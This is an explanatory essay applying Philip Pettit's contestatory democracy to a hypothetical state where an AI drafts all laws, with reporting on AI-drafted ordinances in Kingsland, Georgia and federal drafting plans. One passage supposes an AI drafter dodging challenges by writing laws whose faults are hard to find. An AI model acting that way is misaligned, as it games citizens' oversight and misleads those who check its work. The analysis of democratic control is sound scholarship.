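# AI-Written Policy Under Citizen Challenge and Veto: Contestatory Democracy and Non-Domination

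## What is contestatory democracy, and what regime is in question?

Contestatory democracy is a theory of how a people can control its government, partly through elections and partly through standing opportunities to challenge government decisions. Citizens can bring these challenges in court, before an ombudsman, in the press or on the street, and must have a real prospect of getting the decision changed. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the theory since the 1990s as part of a revival of republican thought, a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the English and American revolutions (and has no link with the US Republican Party).

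AI gives the theory a new application. A state could have an AI system write its laws and regulations and leave citizens to challenge and reject them. Whether people would be free in such a state depends on how one defines freedom, and republicans define it differently from most modern liberals.

### The kindly master

Their standard example is a slave with a gentle owner. The owner has a legal right to treat his slaves as he likes, but he gives few orders, never whips them and mostly lets them spend their days as they please. On Isaiah Berlin's well-known account of liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so these slaves are fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out two awkward consequences of this account. The gentle owner's slaves are freer than a brutal neighbour's, when most of us would say only that they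 are better off. And a slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so stays out of trouble, becomes freer as he gets better at it.

Republicans call all of these slaves unfree. They can act as they do only while the master feels kindly, and nothing except his own inclination keeps him from changing his mind. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* illustrates this by adding a doorkeeper to Berlin's image of a free choice as a row of open doors. If the doorkeeper can shut any door at will, anyone who walks through does so with his permission, even if he never shuts one. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time, but chooses not to, has the same kind of power.

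According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. Domination is being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in this way, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Non-domination, the republican ideal of freedom, is the condition in which no one holds such power over you. Older texts call this power "arbitrary", a word that Pettit says means unchecked and implies no judgment about how well the holder behaves. He also lists agenda-setting as a way of removing an option, which is important when the agent drafts the laws.

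The ideal requires that people be secure enough in their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing their own affairs, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. It does not require protection from every petty nuisance.

Since William Paley in 1785, critics have suspected that talk of non-domination is really about the probability of interference. They ask what a person lacks if his master is practically certain never to interfere. Republicans answer that an exceptionally benevolent master may offer plenty of security but is still a master, so the remedy has to be reducing his power rather than improving his character. That is convincing about slavery, where hardly anyone thinks the cure is a nicer owner. It is a little less obvious for a drafting system that might be far steadier than any slave-owner's temper. Even if the system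 were unlikely to draft badly, which is what matters to someone on Paley's side, a republican would want to know who could stop it if it did.

### From masters to governments

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose an empire governs a colony without giving the inhabitants any say, but mostly leaves them alone. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. The new government interferes more, yet few people would say the country has become less free. Joseph Priestley wrote of the lightly taxed American colonists that a power able to make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

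For republicans, therefore, whether a law reduces freedom depends on who controls its interference. In an example from Pettit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses to return it immediately on a Friday night, he is interfering on her terms, so he does not dominate her. No citizen alone can hold the state to her own terms. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, asks instead that everyone have an equal share in a system of control strong enough that the losers can attribute a decision to tough luck, with no need to suspect a hostile will.

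Republicans disagree about what kind of control is enough to stop power from being arbitrary. For some, such as Frank Lovett, it is enough that effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about reliably constrain it. Pettit and others want the people affected to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. For human governments, the two views often support the same institutions, but for an AI drafter they could lead to different conclusions. A system locked into a fixed, public and effective rulebook might satisfy Lovett's test without any action by citizens, but it would fail Pettit's unless citizens also had some control over the rulebook. Pettit's view is the one that gives contestation a role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, contestation requires three things: officials who must give reasons and expose them to public debate, equal access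 to challenge for every person and group, and impartial forums to hear the challenges.

### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares the division of labour to that of a newspaper. Writers produce the articles, and editors can reject them, ask for changes or let them through, so editors have some control even over articles they leave unchanged. Elections and popular votes on policy give the people authorial control, because through them the people decide what the government proposes or who does the proposing. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and protest give the people editorial control, which is the power to challenge, amend or reject what someone else has drafted. Authors look for ideas, so they guard against false negatives, which are policies that publicly shared reasons support but that the government overlooks or blocks. Editors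 guard against false positives, which are policies adopted although such reasons do not support them, usually because some faction wanted them. The roles overlap in practice, since editors who negotiate over a text end up partly writing it, and Pettit sees no harm in that.

Pettit wants both roles filled and has never proposed that a people could be free as editor alone, so the regime discussed here goes beyond his theory. But there are republican precedents for a people voting yes or no on laws proposed from above. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) recounts that in republican Rome only a magistrate could propose a new law, which the citizens then voted on in their assemblies. Ten tribunes, in a role something like an ombudsman's, heard appeals against officials. In the seventeenth century, James Harrington designed a commonwealth in which a small senate would propose laws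 and a popular assembly would accept or reject them. The Romans did, however, elect their magistrates, which turns out to be important.

### The model regime

In the regime in question, an AI system, the AI drafter, writes all bills and regulations. This is a simplified model and goes well beyond any use that governments now make of AI in drafting. No parliament or ministry writes a competing text, and citizens cannot put one of their own to a vote. What they have is a set of editorial powers:

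- a right to reasons: the drafter publishes the grounds for each measure along with the measure;
- access to the courts, for anyone who thinks a measure unlawful or its stated grounds unsound;
- an ombudsman, meaning an independent official who investigates complaints from people who could not afford a lawsuit;
- a popular vote that can strike a measure down.

On paper, this regime supplies reasons, access and forums. The popular vote goes further, because voters can strike down a law without giving any reason, whereas Pettit's editor must argue that a decision lacks the support of reasons the community shares.

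Suppose a dry country charges everyone the same flat price for water, with a discount for farms. Its groundwater is falling and its mains leak. The drafter writes a national water-pricing law under which every household gets a first block of water cheaply, anything above that costs several times as much, the farm discount ends, and the extra revenue pays for new pipes. The published reasons are the state of the groundwater and the cost of repairs. A farmer in the driest province thinks the law will ruin her. A family of seven in a small flat uses up its cheap block halfway through every month, because the block is the same size however many people live in a household. In Pettit's terms, the law interferes with both the farmer and the family, since it attaches a penalty to options they had before. Whether it also dominates them depends on who controls that interference.

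Suppose the law also contains an exemption for bottling plants, and nobody can find a public reason for it. That would be a false positive, and a court or a vote could catch it. Now suppose the best policy would have been a cheap block for each person, but the drafter never wrote one. That is a false negative, and the citizens' powers are much weaker against it. If they strike the law down, the reversion point applies, meaning whatever policy holds when a proposal fails. Here that is the old flat price with the farm discount. The family of seven can get rid of the new tariff, but voting against it won't produce the tariff they need. Their best hope is that the drafter's next proposal is closer to it.

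### Two versions

The regime has two versions, which differ in what happens when nobody acts. In the *challenge version*, a measure takes effect on its scheduled date unless someone stops it by winning in court, persuading the ombudsman to intervene, or collecting enough signatures to force a popular vote and winning it. In the *approval version*, a measure takes effect only if voters approve it. If voters don't care about water prices and take no action, a new tariff replaces the flat price under the challenge version but not under the approval version.

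The two versions also require work from different people. Under the challenge version, the farmer has to notice the law, understand how it will affect her and find thousands of others willing to sign before it takes effect, whereas under the approval version the people who want the pipes mended have to turn out a majority. Approval probably gives citizens firmer control over a single big law. But a modern state issues so many regulations that voters who had to approve each one would soon be approving them in bundles or without reading them, which would mean little more than not objecting.

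### Who sets the mandate

The drafter needs a mandate, meaning some instruction about what good policy is, such as how to weigh a farmer's livelihood against the level of the groundwater. The model leaves open whether elections choose this mandate. Parties might campaign on rival mandates, with the winner's installed for a term. Citizens would then keep some real authorial control even though no human wrote the law. Alternatively, a founding convention, a panel of experts or the company that built the system might fix the mandate, in which case citizens would have only editorial control.

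In his more recent work, Pettit uses the term "selectional control" for control over who holds public power, whether by election or by supervised appointment. He would appoint judges, statisticians and the people who set interest rates, because each has a narrow brief against which others can check them, and elections would tempt them to please a faction. For authorities with a general brief, he prefers election. A drafter of all bills and regulations has about as general a brief as one could imagine, so by his criterion it seems to need an elected mandate. Pettit favors elections mainly because they commit everyone who takes part to the freedoms of speech and information that contestation depends on, rather than because they pick the best candidate, which they may do badly. A regime without elections would have to find some other support for those freedoms.

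Domination requires an agent, and the choice of mandate also affects where to look for one. Pettit counts as an agent any system that can reliably bring about its goals across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A capable drafting system might well qualify, but he adds that a dominating agent has to be aware of its power, which is harder to establish for a machine. Whether or not the system qualifies, the state that enforces the water law is an agent on any account, and so is whoever can rewrite the mandate. If that is a company which nobody else can check, its good intentions no more remove the domination than a slave-owner's would.

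### Freedom and results

Whether this regime secures non-domination is a separate question from whether it makes policy worse. A gentle master's slaves may eat better than the free labourers next door, but they are still slaves. Similarly, a water tariff that nobody could have stopped would leave the farmer dominated even if it were excellent policy, and a majority that rejected the same tariff in anger might be acting freely but making a serious mistake. Pettit draws a similar distinction when he defends the dispersal of power within the state. He treats the objection that dispersal undermines democratic control separately from the objection that it creates too many veto points and so causes gridlock. Non-domination is also one good among several, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and can conflict with the others. Even if the regime clearly secured freedom, it would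 remain an open question how far the groundwater might fall while citizens collected signatures.

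## How much law and regulation does AI already draft?

Nobody has counted the laws and regulations that AI has helped draft. Few officials volunteer that a chatbot helped write a law, so most of what the public knows comes from records requests, leaks and accidental disclosures. In the autumn of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 American local governments for transcripts of the chatbot sessions used to draft their laws. He reports in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) that some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, a handful sent screenshots of a few chats, and one city sent everything he had asked for.

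Surveys of government staff help only a little in estimating how much law AI drafts. More than 40% of US public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, but that figure includes people tidying up emails. City staff in Washington state, whose chat logs reporters obtained that year, mostly wanted help with tasks such as debugging code and formatting spreadsheets, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 a fifth of staff in US state legislatures said they used AI and another two-fifths were considering it. None of these figures distinguishes aides who use AI to check a citation from those who ask it for a whole bill.

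### Kingsland, Georgia

Kingsland, which has about 20,000 residents, was the only city that sent everything. Lee Spell has been its city manager, an appointed administrator, since 2014, and he often does work that an in-house lawyer or a grant writer would do elsewhere. He gave Hsieh the full history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. At first he mostly used it to revise emails. By the spring of 2025 he was using it almost every working day, and its drafts were setting rules on zoning exceptions, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers.

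Late in 2025 Spell heard talk of a data center coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found a set of rules proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and on 23 December he pasted them into ChatGPT and asked for a new ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and later wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble and the standards for water and noise. The council passed it 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that." Nobody had told the council that a chatbot had written most of it, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), and the city had no written policy on using AI.

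Kingsland's ordinance confined major data centers to industrial zones and required a special permit, closed-loop cooling and a distance of 500 feet from housing (300 in some cases), according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that one of the zones the ordinance named, "heavy industrial", does not exist in Kingsland, and that the city manager could waive the cooling requirement. More seriously, it reports that the city had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision.

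Eleven days after the vote, a businessman named Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local conservation group, and learned about the missing hearing. Later that day, while writing a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

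By then opposition was widespread. The commander of the nearby naval submarine base made what The Current (2026) calls an unusual plea against the project, and Tovey withdrew his request. Residents rallied with the slogan *'We will be back'* (News4JAX, 2026). Spell apologized in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days while it heard from the public. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council eventually rescinded the ordinance.

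In Pettit's terms, this was successful editorial control. People outside the government found a fault in how the city had made a law, objected, and got rid of the law. They did so without the chat logs, which became public more than six months later. Their complaints about data centers and the missing hearing would have been equally valid if Spell had written the ordinance himself.

A more routine ordinance, on backflow (water running the wrong way through the pipes), passed more easily. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for rules on the subject. ChatGPT produced a draft and offered to turn it into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff and customers. Spell accepted each offer. The session lasted about three minutes, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost word for word. Hsieh later learned from the water superintendent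 that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent did not recognize another of the fees.

A fee that nobody at the water department can justify is a small false positive, and no crowd is going to rally against it. The session also makes it unclear who set the goal. Spell wanted backflow rules, but ChatGPT suggested the fee resolution. Transformer found that from April 2025, more than half of the chatbot's replies to him ended by proposing a next step. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from. It is hard to see how a right to reasons would have helped someone challenging that resolution.

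Spell defends the practice by saying that he and his colleagues review every ordinance, and that the city uses a draft unedited if it meets the city's needs. This defence has some merit, since small cities copied one another's ordinances long before chatbots, and a council that approved a borrowed DeKalb text without scrutiny would have been no more attentive. But somebody in DeKalb could presumably have explained the borrowed text.

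### Federal agencies

US federal agencies make binding regulations under powers that Congress gives them. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, responds to the significant ones and issues a final version.

The Department of Transportation has the most ambitious known plan to automate the drafting of regulations. Its rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying chemicals, among other things. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department's leaders intended to draft rules with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He entered a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled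 that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to the meeting notes. By then, a staff member said, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

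Other agencies report narrower uses. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has listed a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a system called SweetREX in regulatory decisions. Private contractors build many such systems, and a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, warns that procurement rules often do not require the openness that rulemaking is supposed to have.

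Several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, are also using or testing AI on public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. This isn't drafting, but it matters for contestation because commenting is the easiest formal way for a citizen to challenge a federal rule. If one AI system drafts a rule and another summarizes the objections, an official could approve the rule without reading much of it or of the objections.

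Agencies so far disclose their use of AI in general terms. A 2022 law requires them to publish inventories of how they use AI, but an inventory can show that the Treasury has a drafting tool without showing which rules it drafted. In 2025 the advocacy group Governing for Impact sought more detail in a comment on a proposed civil service rule, asking the Office of Personnel Management whether AI had played any part and, if so, what the prompts and outputs were and how staff had checked them. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, thinks an agency probably must give such a comment a reasoned response, but concedes that existing disclosure duties may not cover every use of AI.

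Critics differ in how far they would restrict AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposes any use of it in rulemaking. Its memo, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), relies heavily on comparing AI to a phone's predictive text, which badly understates what current models can do. Ascher's argument is stronger because it would still hold if the models improved greatly. He would let agencies use AI much as they use junior staff, provided someone senior really reviews the work and the agency generates no more AI text than its reviewers can get through. He would not use AI where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work afresh. The Transportation plan looks bad by that standard even if Gemini drafts well. The department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it would be producing rules faster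 with fewer people to review them.

### Congress

The same squeeze seems to have started in the House of Representatives, where lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into statutory language. Staff and outside groups now bring the office drafts from ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Politico investigation, reports that the office spends more time repairing these drafts than writing the bills from scratch would take. Typical faults are wrong terms and incorrect citations, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

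The claim about repair time deserves some caution, because it comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office on technology, and nobody appears to have timed the work. The office is stretched. Requests for legislation in 2025 were up 72% on two years earlier, according to Gizmodo, and 58% of its 78 attorneys have less than ten years' service. But its workload was already heavy in the Congress of 2023–24, when it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 46% more amendments than eight years before. Chatbots can't account for all of that. They plausibly let anyone produce a text that looks finished, so the lawyers have to work out what its sponsor meant before they can fix it.

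It is unclear how many members' offices use AI to draft legislation, and Congress imposes few checks on aides who do. One Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot, and that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions for lawmakers to ask them. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's use of Claude on language for the annual defence bill became known because some of the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record.

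### National programmes

Outside the United States, there are some notable firsts but little evidence of routine AI lawmaking. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance written by AI, which Schneier and Sanders call the first law written entirely that way. It went through the ordinary legislative process. Within a year, the French government had built a model to help parliament handle amendments. The model helps people work through texts that others have proposed, and parliament still votes on them.

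In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a "regulatory intelligence" plan under which AI would help write and revise the country's laws. The government set this goal itself and would approve the results, and citizens cannot stop a law by popular vote. The announcement shows only what the government intends, so it isn't evidence that AI has already drafted laws there.

### Distance from the model regime

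The American cases divide the work as follows.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who wrote the text | Who approves | Who can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsland data center ordinance | City manager | ChatGPT, reworking another county's proposal | City council | Residents, though without the required hearing; the courts |
| Transportation rules (planned) | Department leaders | Gemini, with staff correcting it | The department, after White House review | Anyone, by public comment and then in court |
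| House bills | Members, aides and outside groups | Chatbots, then the office's lawyers | Both chambers and the president | Other members before the vote; the courts afterwards |

In all of these cases, people can still write a competing text, and a human body must approve a text before it becomes law. Neither is true of the challenge version of the model regime, so present practice is formally far from it. But the backflow package came rather close in substance, because the city did little more than fail to object when it adopted a three-minute draft almost word for word, including a wrong fee.

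Unlike Kingsland's residents, citizens in the model regime would also know that AI had written the law. Knowing this in time can change the argument. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that two commissioners in Fulton County, also in Georgia, quarrelled in September 2026, before the meeting, over agenda items that one of them said AI had drafted in whole or part. In Kingsland the question could not come up, because the person who knew about the AI drafting had not mentioned it.

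It is hard to tell how typical Kingsland is. It has a small staff, and Spell used a free account without the best models. Still, he was unusual in Hsieh's search because of his openness, and there is no particular reason to think he was equally unusual in how he used the chatbot. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies AI in local government at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

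## How does editorial control work, and why do critics doubt it?

The residents of Kingsland controlled their data center ordinance by objecting until the council rescinded it. Philip Pettit thinks people can also control laws they never challenge, and that under a good constitution they don't need to challenge most laws. He explains how in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004), a short paper whose title suggests why other democratic theorists object.

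### Shared reasons instead of a common will

Pettit starts from two views of what democracy is for. On the familiar one, a self-governing people is like a person who runs her own life. It forms a will and gives itself laws, and it expresses that will through referendums and elections. Pettit doubts that millions of voters can form the sort of agent that has a will. In his 2024 paper on dispersing power, Pettit adds a well-known finding from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting: majorities can contradict one another. The water tariffs can illustrate it. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups with these preferences:

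| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Flat price | Cheap block per household | Cheap block per person |
| Group 2 | Cheap block per household | Cheap block per person | Flat price |
| Group 3 | Cheap block per person | Flat price | Cheap block per household |

Two-thirds of voters prefer the flat price to the household block, two-thirds prefer the household block to the personal block, and two-thirds prefer the personal block to the flat price. Every tariff loses to another, so there is no good way to say which one the people want.

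On the view Pettit prefers, democracy is a way of making government follow public reasons. When a community argues about policy, some considerations emerge that everyone treats as relevant, expects everyone else to treat as relevant, and so on. Some are neutral, such as general prosperity or the assurance that nobody enjoys special privileges. Others are complaints from particular groups that the rest accept as reasonable, such as Pettit's example that a proposal would make life difficult for people in rural areas. The farmer's and the large family's complaints about the water law would therefore count. The bottling plants' wish for cheaper water than everyone else would not, nor would an appeal to a religious ideal that only some citizens hold.

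People who agree on which considerations matter usually disagree about their weight. Pettit argues that the reasons they share may then favour a procedure for settling the matter, such as a majority vote among representatives, an impartial umpire or even a lottery. A policy is justified if public reasons support it directly, or if they support the procedure that produced it. Much of the later criticism is about this appeal to procedure.

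Government can go wrong by missing what public reasons support (a false negative) or by adopting what they don't support (a false positive). Elections help with false negatives because candidates compete to find popular ideas, and the prospect of the next election holds them to their programmes, although Pettit concedes that campaign money and lobbying routinely distort the competition. He thinks elections are much worse at preventing false positives, which contestation is meant to catch. A majority can vote for its own interests at everyone else's expense, or insiders with office, connections or wealth can slip their interests into policy without the public noticing, as someone presumably did with the bottling exemption.

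The division is not strict, because challenges also reveal interests and facts that even well-meaning rulers have overlooked, as Roussin (2013) points out in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?*. When the family of seven complains about the household block, the drafter may learn something it had not considered. In an ordinary democracy, a rival party could then put a cheap block for each person in its programme, whereas in the model regime the outcome depends entirely on how the drafter responds.

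### Control without intervening

According to Pettit, a newspaper editor controls what the paper prints in three ways, and citizens can control laws in the same three ways.

An editor has virtual control over articles that she prints unchanged, because she could have stopped them and shares responsibility for them with the writer. Citizens likewise have virtual control over the water law if it takes effect unchallenged, provided they could and would have stopped it had they found it unacceptable. Inhibitory control works through the writer's expectations. A reporter leaves out a claim that she knows the editor will cut, and the drafter leaves out the bottling exemption because a court would probably reject it. Editors exercise interventional control visibly, by rejecting a piece, changing it or negotiating with its author. Similarly, a court might strike out the exemption, the ombudsman might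 get the family a larger allowance, or voters might reject the whole tariff.

Only interventional control involves anyone doing anything to the law. The other two kinds exist because the government would have acted differently if people's views had been different. This is a reasonable notion of control, since a driving instructor with dual pedals controls the car even during a lesson when she never touches the brake.

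People's silence about a law is evidence that they control it only if they know about the law and can act against it. Pettit includes this condition in his 2024 account, where the people who hold the levers must be "manifestly able" to use them and must leave them alone because they are more or less satisfied. Kingsland's customers would not have been exercising virtual control when they paid a backflow fee every year without knowing that it should have been a one-time charge. If a state issued thousands of AI-written rules, people would often fail to object because they didn't know about the rules.

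Inhibitory control works only if whoever writes the law wants to avoid being overruled. Officials and politicians do, because a defeat in court is embarrassing and they may lose their jobs over it. An AI drafter would anticipate challenges only if its mandate or training gave it some reason to avoid them. It might then anticipate them very well, perhaps better than any ministry. But it could also avoid challenges by writing laws whose faults were hard to find, and a count of successful challenges would not distinguish those laws from sound ones.

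### Making challenges easier, or unnecessary

An editor who had to fight every writer over every paragraph would soon give up. Newspapers therefore issue guidelines and ask writers to discuss their articles beforehand. Pettit thinks constitutions should likewise include some devices that make contestation easier and others that prevent the need for it.

Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen help people contest government decisions. Pettit argues that these bodies must be separate from the people who made the decision, because otherwise they would not properly test it and no complainant would trust them. He also describes three kinds of device that forestall challenges. Constitutional limits rule out in advance the things that people would certainly and rightly contest. For example, a constitutional right to enough water for drinking and washing would save poor households from fighting each new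 tariff. Consultation requires a government to publish its proposals and take comments before it decides. Arm's-length appointments move certain decisions from elected politicians to officials such as auditors and statisticians, whom the politicians cannot direct from day to day.

The model regime has many facilitating devices but few forestalling ones. Apart from any higher law its courts apply, all of its editorial powers begin after the drafter has published a measure. The most serious omission is consultation, which would let the public help shape a law as well as stop it. With consultation, the large family could ask for a personal block while the text could still be changed.

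Critics most dislike arm's-length appointments, which Pettit defends by listing ways that elections tempt politicians away from public reasons. The most obvious temptation is self-interest. Politicians should not draw the boundaries of their own constituencies, and many countries have given the job to independent commissions. Pettit would go further and have a similar commission approve large spending projects that benefit marginal seats.

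Another is popular passion, and his example is criminal sentencing. However well a lenient system works, sooner or later someone on a light sentence will commit a horrifying crime. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over the case of Willy Horton, who had committed such a crime while on leave from a prison in the state. Yet Massachusetts had comparatively good crime figures. Pettit would have parliament appoint a commission of experts and representative citizens to set sentencing guidelines according to their overall costs and benefits.

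Moral ideals can mislead voters too. Pettit supposes that legal, regulated brothels do less harm than illegal ones, and imagines a referendum on whether to keep them legal. Many people would vote on whether they approve of prostitution rather than on which system does less harm, since no single vote decides the outcome. Finally, small groups with a lot to lose organize better than large groups whose members each gain a little, which is why disputes over where to put prisons and airports turn into battles between lobbies. For these disputes he suggests a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of perhaps three hundred people studies and discusses an issue before giving an opinion.

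These are also arguments against letting the public strike down laws by popular vote. A campaign could turn a vote on water prices into a vote for or against farmers, and the farmers losing their discount would be much easier to organize than the households saving a little each month. Pettit assumes in the 2004 paper that government by plebiscite is infeasible and would be hostile to deliberation. He therefore had reason to distrust the popular veto, which is the strongest power citizens have in the model regime.

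### From contestability to three kinds of control

Pettit's account of what makes a government democratic has changed in ways that matter for an AI drafter. In *Republicanism* (1997), he came close to defining democracy as contestability. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 144*, the book held that government actions had to be able to survive popular contestation but did not have to originate in the popular will. Contestation had to be deliberative, with decisions based on considerations of common interest. It also had to be open to people of every background, and government had to respond to it. This formulation is the most favourable to the model regime, because a law could meet it no matter who wrote it.

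In the papers that followed, up to 2004, elections and contestation became the two dimensions of democracy. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit made an equal share in control the central requirement. He argues that state coercion does not dominate people who "share equally in democratic control of the direction it takes", and he uses the tough-luck test to judge whether a system achieves this. Silva (2015), in *Non-domination and Political Institutions*, explains that control in the 2012 book combines influence with direction. An ordinary citizen who steps into a busy junction and tries to direct the traffic may influence it without controlling it. A popular veto clearly gives voters influence over water prices, but much less say over the direction those prices take.

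By 2024 Pettit was sorting the devices of popular control into three groups: disciplinary, contestatory and selectional. The middle column of this table shows the main devices that Pettit (2024) lists in *Democracy* for an ordinary democracy, and the right-hand column shows their nearest equivalents in the model regime.

| Control | Pettit's devices | Model regime |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | Two legislative chambers, independent courts, the rule of law, constitutional rights, duties to justify decisions, a professional public service | Published reasons; courts and the law they apply |
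| Contestatory | Protest in the courts, the media and the streets; campaign groups, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies acting for the public | Court challenges, the ombudsman, the popular vote |
| Selectional | Elections for offices with a general brief; open, rule-bound appointment for offices with a narrow one | None, unless elections choose the drafter's mandate |

People can use these controls themselves, which Pettit calls hands-on control, or rely on others to use them, which he calls arm's-length control. Either kind can be active or on standby. Standby control covers most of what he earlier called virtual control, and he now treats inhibiting officials as one of its effects.

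The 2024 list includes no popular veto over ordinary laws. Pettit does support citizen-initiated referendums, with protection against lobbies, but for changing the constitutional framework. In notes from 2025, Pettit says that democratic control should ideally hold government to the community's expectations and, within those, to policies that have been through an election. An AI drafter under an elected mandate could perhaps meet that second condition, but one whose mandate came from its manufacturer could not, no matter how many of its laws survived a challenge.

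### Who does the editing?

Most of the editors in Pettit's system are professionals. Judges and ombudsmen hear the complaints, specialist campaign groups bring many of them, and constitutional rules stop others from arising. Roussin thinks it is strange to call this popular contestation. In her title, she asks whether it is contestatory democracy or a way of contesting democracy, and she leans towards the second. She objects to official bodies that correct elected governments even though voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. She has no complaint against protest movements or investigative journalism.

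According to Roussin, Pettit replies that popular control does not require popular action. Citizens can control a government passively, through an arrangement of powers that makes it serve their common interests, and dividing the labour achieves this better than having everyone take part. He admits that the official channels depend on a public willing to mobilize, as the civil rights and women's movements did. But a modern state produces far more complaints than mass protest could handle, and he thinks a great public debate would be the worst way to hear some of them.

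This is right about action, but it fits poorly with Pettit's own test for passive control, which is that the government would act differently if people's views were different. Independent judges are not supposed to follow public opinion. If the whole country changed its mind about the farm discount overnight, a court reviewing the water law should still rule as it would have the day before. So a court may check the drafter without being an instrument of popular control. Pettit gives a better answer in his 2024 list, where citizens control the courts indirectly because they control the constitution that sets them up. How much control this gives them depends on how easily they can amend the constitution, and Pettit himself thinks the US constitution is needlessly hard to amend.

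In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), John McCormick argues that elections and appointed bodies both favour the wealthy and well connected, and that ordinary citizens need their own institutions to hold them in check. He would revive the Roman tribunate, with members drawn by lot. According to a commentary published by IEET, a think tank, Pettit wants to take some decisions out of elected politicians' hands partly because wealthy lobbies influence them. Both men want to limit the power of wealth, but their remedies are opposed, and McCormick has a point that Pettit's relies on people who are seldom poor. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues from within republican theory that equal influence would require lowering the social and economic barriers to becoming a legislator, and that Pettit does not provide for this.

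Pettit has moved some way towards these critics. Roussin complained in 2013 that Pettit never mentioned the tribunes, despite drawing on the Roman tradition, and pointed to the citizens' assemblies of British Columbia and Iceland as more democratic models. In 2024 Pettit described the tribunes with approval and included citizens' assemblies among his many contestatory devices, though he does not give the assemblies a veto.

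### Expert judgment and political judgment

Nadia Urbinati objects to the idea of depoliticizing decisions. Her *Unpolitical Democracy* describes a wider trend among philosophers who consider themselves friends of democracy but dislike its partisanship, and who have come to idealize judges and experts. Urbinati thinks political judgment is different from deciding a case or looking for a correct result. When parties disagree about pensions or punishment, they are disagreeing about what kind of community to have, and no neutral body can find the answer for them. Roussin adds that experts still have political opinions even when they don't face elections.

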